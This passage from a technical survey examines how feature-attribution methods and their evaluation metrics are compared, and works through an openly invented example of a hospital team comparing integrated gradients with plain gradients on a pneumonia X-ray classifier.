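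Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice. They say it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and robustness, although no method ranks high on everything. Their results support this for images, where its average rank on the faithfulness metrics was between 5 and 6, compared with between 8 and 9 for IG. On point clouds, it ranked only near the middle of the 14 methods, averaging 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness. LIME had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds (5.2) but was among the least robust methods.

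Averaging over references helped DeepLIFT on images too, improving its average faithfulness rank from 7.5 to 4.8, but on point clouds it worsened the rank from 5.8 to 8.2. Rankings carried over better between datasets and networks of the same input type, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family.

An average over metrics also depends on which metrics are in it. Six of the eleven faithfulness metrics remove or restore features in order of their scores, so this kind of test makes up most of the faithfulness average. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) notes that little is known about how much metrics of the same family duplicate each other. Metrics can also agree because they share a flaw. LATEC's three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but all of them treat pixels as unrelated, so they rated the compact regions of Grad-CAM as more complex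 than scattered single pixels. Klein and colleagues advise caution with those results. They also left out tests with known answers, so LATEC compares methods with each other and cannot show that the top-ranked method is faithful.

### Testing the metrics

If metrics conflict, some may be less reliable than others. MetaQuantus, the framework of Hedström and colleagues, tests a metric by disturbing the image or the network's weights. A change counts as harmless if the predicted class stays the same and as destructive if it doesn't. The framework averages four results, each between 0 and 1:

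- after harmless changes, the metric's scores have a similar distribution to before;
- after harmless changes, it ranks the attribution methods as before;
- after destructive changes, its scores have a different distribution;
- after destructive changes, it rates the attributions worse than before.

The 2024 study of revised randomization tests used the same framework. Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten metrics, and none scored close to 1. The table gives six of their results on ImageNet. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for changes to the image and the second is for changes to the weights.

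| Metric | Overall | Same ranks after harmless changes | Worse ratings after destructive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (deletion) | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| Model randomization test | 0.70 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.20, 0.03 |
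| Complexity | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.12 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the scores of randomly chosen groups of features with the effect of removing them. The ImageNet test ranked three attribution methods, so random rankings would match a third of the time, and the rankings from faithfulness correlation matched no more often. This is a strong reason not to rank methods by it without many more samples. Destructive changes hardly affected the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the object fills much of the picture, the highest-scoring pixel of almost any attribution will lie on it.

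The overall score needs more careful interpretation because the first of its four results is an average p-value, which is high when two sets of scores look alike. If harmless changes cause only random fluctuation, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so even a good metric with some randomness cannot reach 1.

An attribution can faithfully describe a damaged network, but the last criterion assumes that attributions get worse when the network does. In a linear model, IG exactly predicts the effect of setting features to their reference values, whatever the weights are. Infidelity would correctly be 0 before and after the weights were replaced, and MetaQuantus would give infidelity a lower score because its value didn't change.

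A metric that measures nothing about explanations can also pass nearly every part of the test. Suppose a metric does not use the attribution and instead reports the network's probability for the class it originally predicted, plus a small fixed bonus for each method. Harmless changes would barely affect its scores and never alter its ranking of the methods. Destructive changes would usually lower its scores sharply, because the network would then predict another class.

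Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric may not be valid, and their experiments cover only image classifiers. MetaQuantus is most useful for rejecting metrics that give different rankings for practically the same input. Adding more layers of checks does not solve the problem of validity. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes this regress, in which metrics evaluate methods and further tests evaluate the metrics. A case with a known answer can end the regress, but only for questions that resemble that case.

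### A protocol for comparing two methods

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist. Three items specify the question: the model and output, the features and how the heat map displays them, and the reference. Four specify the method: how it treats absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its numerical error. The last three are a randomization test, at least one faithfulness and one stability metric, and the known failure modes that apply.

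The survey also recommends checking these specifications before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. Both methods should explain the same output over the same features, use the same references, and treat absent features the same way. Each should also have a small numerical error.

The checklist makes a single attribution reproducible, but a comparison needs more. The survey's own example reports an insertion score of 0.74 for IG without giving the replacement value or the score of a random ranking, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good. Adding controls and repetitions gives the following protocol:

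1. Name the question, the output and the reference.
2. Check that the attributions have converged.
3. Vary the reference and the replacement value separately.
4. Include a random ranking and an edge detector as controls.
5. Report the spread over inputs and over retrained networks.
6. Add a test with a known answer.

Suppose a hospital team wants to compare IG with the plain gradient on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The numbers below are invented.

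The team asks how much each pixel contributes to the pneumonia logit, relative to either a black image or the average X-ray. Because this is the contribution question, the team tests the gradient only as a way of ranking pixels. If the gradient does badly, the team can conclude that it is a poor substitute for contribution scores, but not that its slopes are wrong.

With 50 steps, the sum of IG's scores differs by 8% from the difference in output between the input and the reference. With 200 steps the gap is 1%, and using 400 leaves the ranking of pixels almost unchanged. The team can therefore rule out numerical error as the main cause of any difference between the methods.

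They then run a deletion test on 500 X-rays, recording the probability of the predicted class. Lower values are better.

| Ranking | Replaced by black | Replaced by average X-ray | Replaced by blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| IG, average reference | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Edge detector | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

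IG's largest leads, 0.12 and 0.11, occur when the reference and the replacement value are the same. When one is black and the other is the average X-ray, the leads shrink to 0.04 and 0.01. A team that tested only matching pairs would have credited IG with an advantage that comes mostly from the match.

With blur, the gradient beats both versions of IG, but an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, beats the gradient. The team therefore can't count the blur column as evidence for the gradient. Every method beats the random ranking, but that is too easy to be strong evidence for any of them.

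When black replaces the pixels, IG with the average reference does better than the gradient by a mean of 0.04 over 500 X-rays. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across X-rays, so the 95% interval for the mean is about 0.02 to 0.06. For this network and this test, IG is better on average, but it does better on only 58% of the individual X-rays.

The team also trains five more networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the images. IG's leads on these networks are 0.09, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01. The mean is again 0.04, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.09. So the team can't yet claim that IG does better on networks trained this way in general, and testing thousands more X-rays on the first network would not change that.

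To test the methods against a known answer, the researchers add a small square to the corner of every X-ray, white for pneumonia and black for healthy, and train a network on the altered images. Swapping the squares reverses nearly all of the network's predictions, which confirms that it relies on them. They also train a second network on X-rays with randomly coloured squares, and swapping those does not affect its predictions. The table shows how often each method gives the square the highest score.

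| Method | Network that uses the square | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 47% | 3% |
| IG, average reference | 93% | 4% |
| Plain gradient | 61% | 6% |
| Edge detector | 88% | 88% |

The edge detector looks almost as good as the best method in the first column, but the second column shows that it highlights the square whether or not the network uses the square. IG with a black reference misses every black square, and it would also miss the black corners of the decoy digits. Saturation may explain why the gradient misses squares.

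The team can conclude that IG with the average reference is the best of these methods for finding a corner marker that this kind of network relies on. The tests don't establish whether it is more faithful in general or would reveal a shortcut spread over the whole X-ray. The gradient is still the right method for a radiographer who wants to know how a slight change in brightness would affect the prediction.
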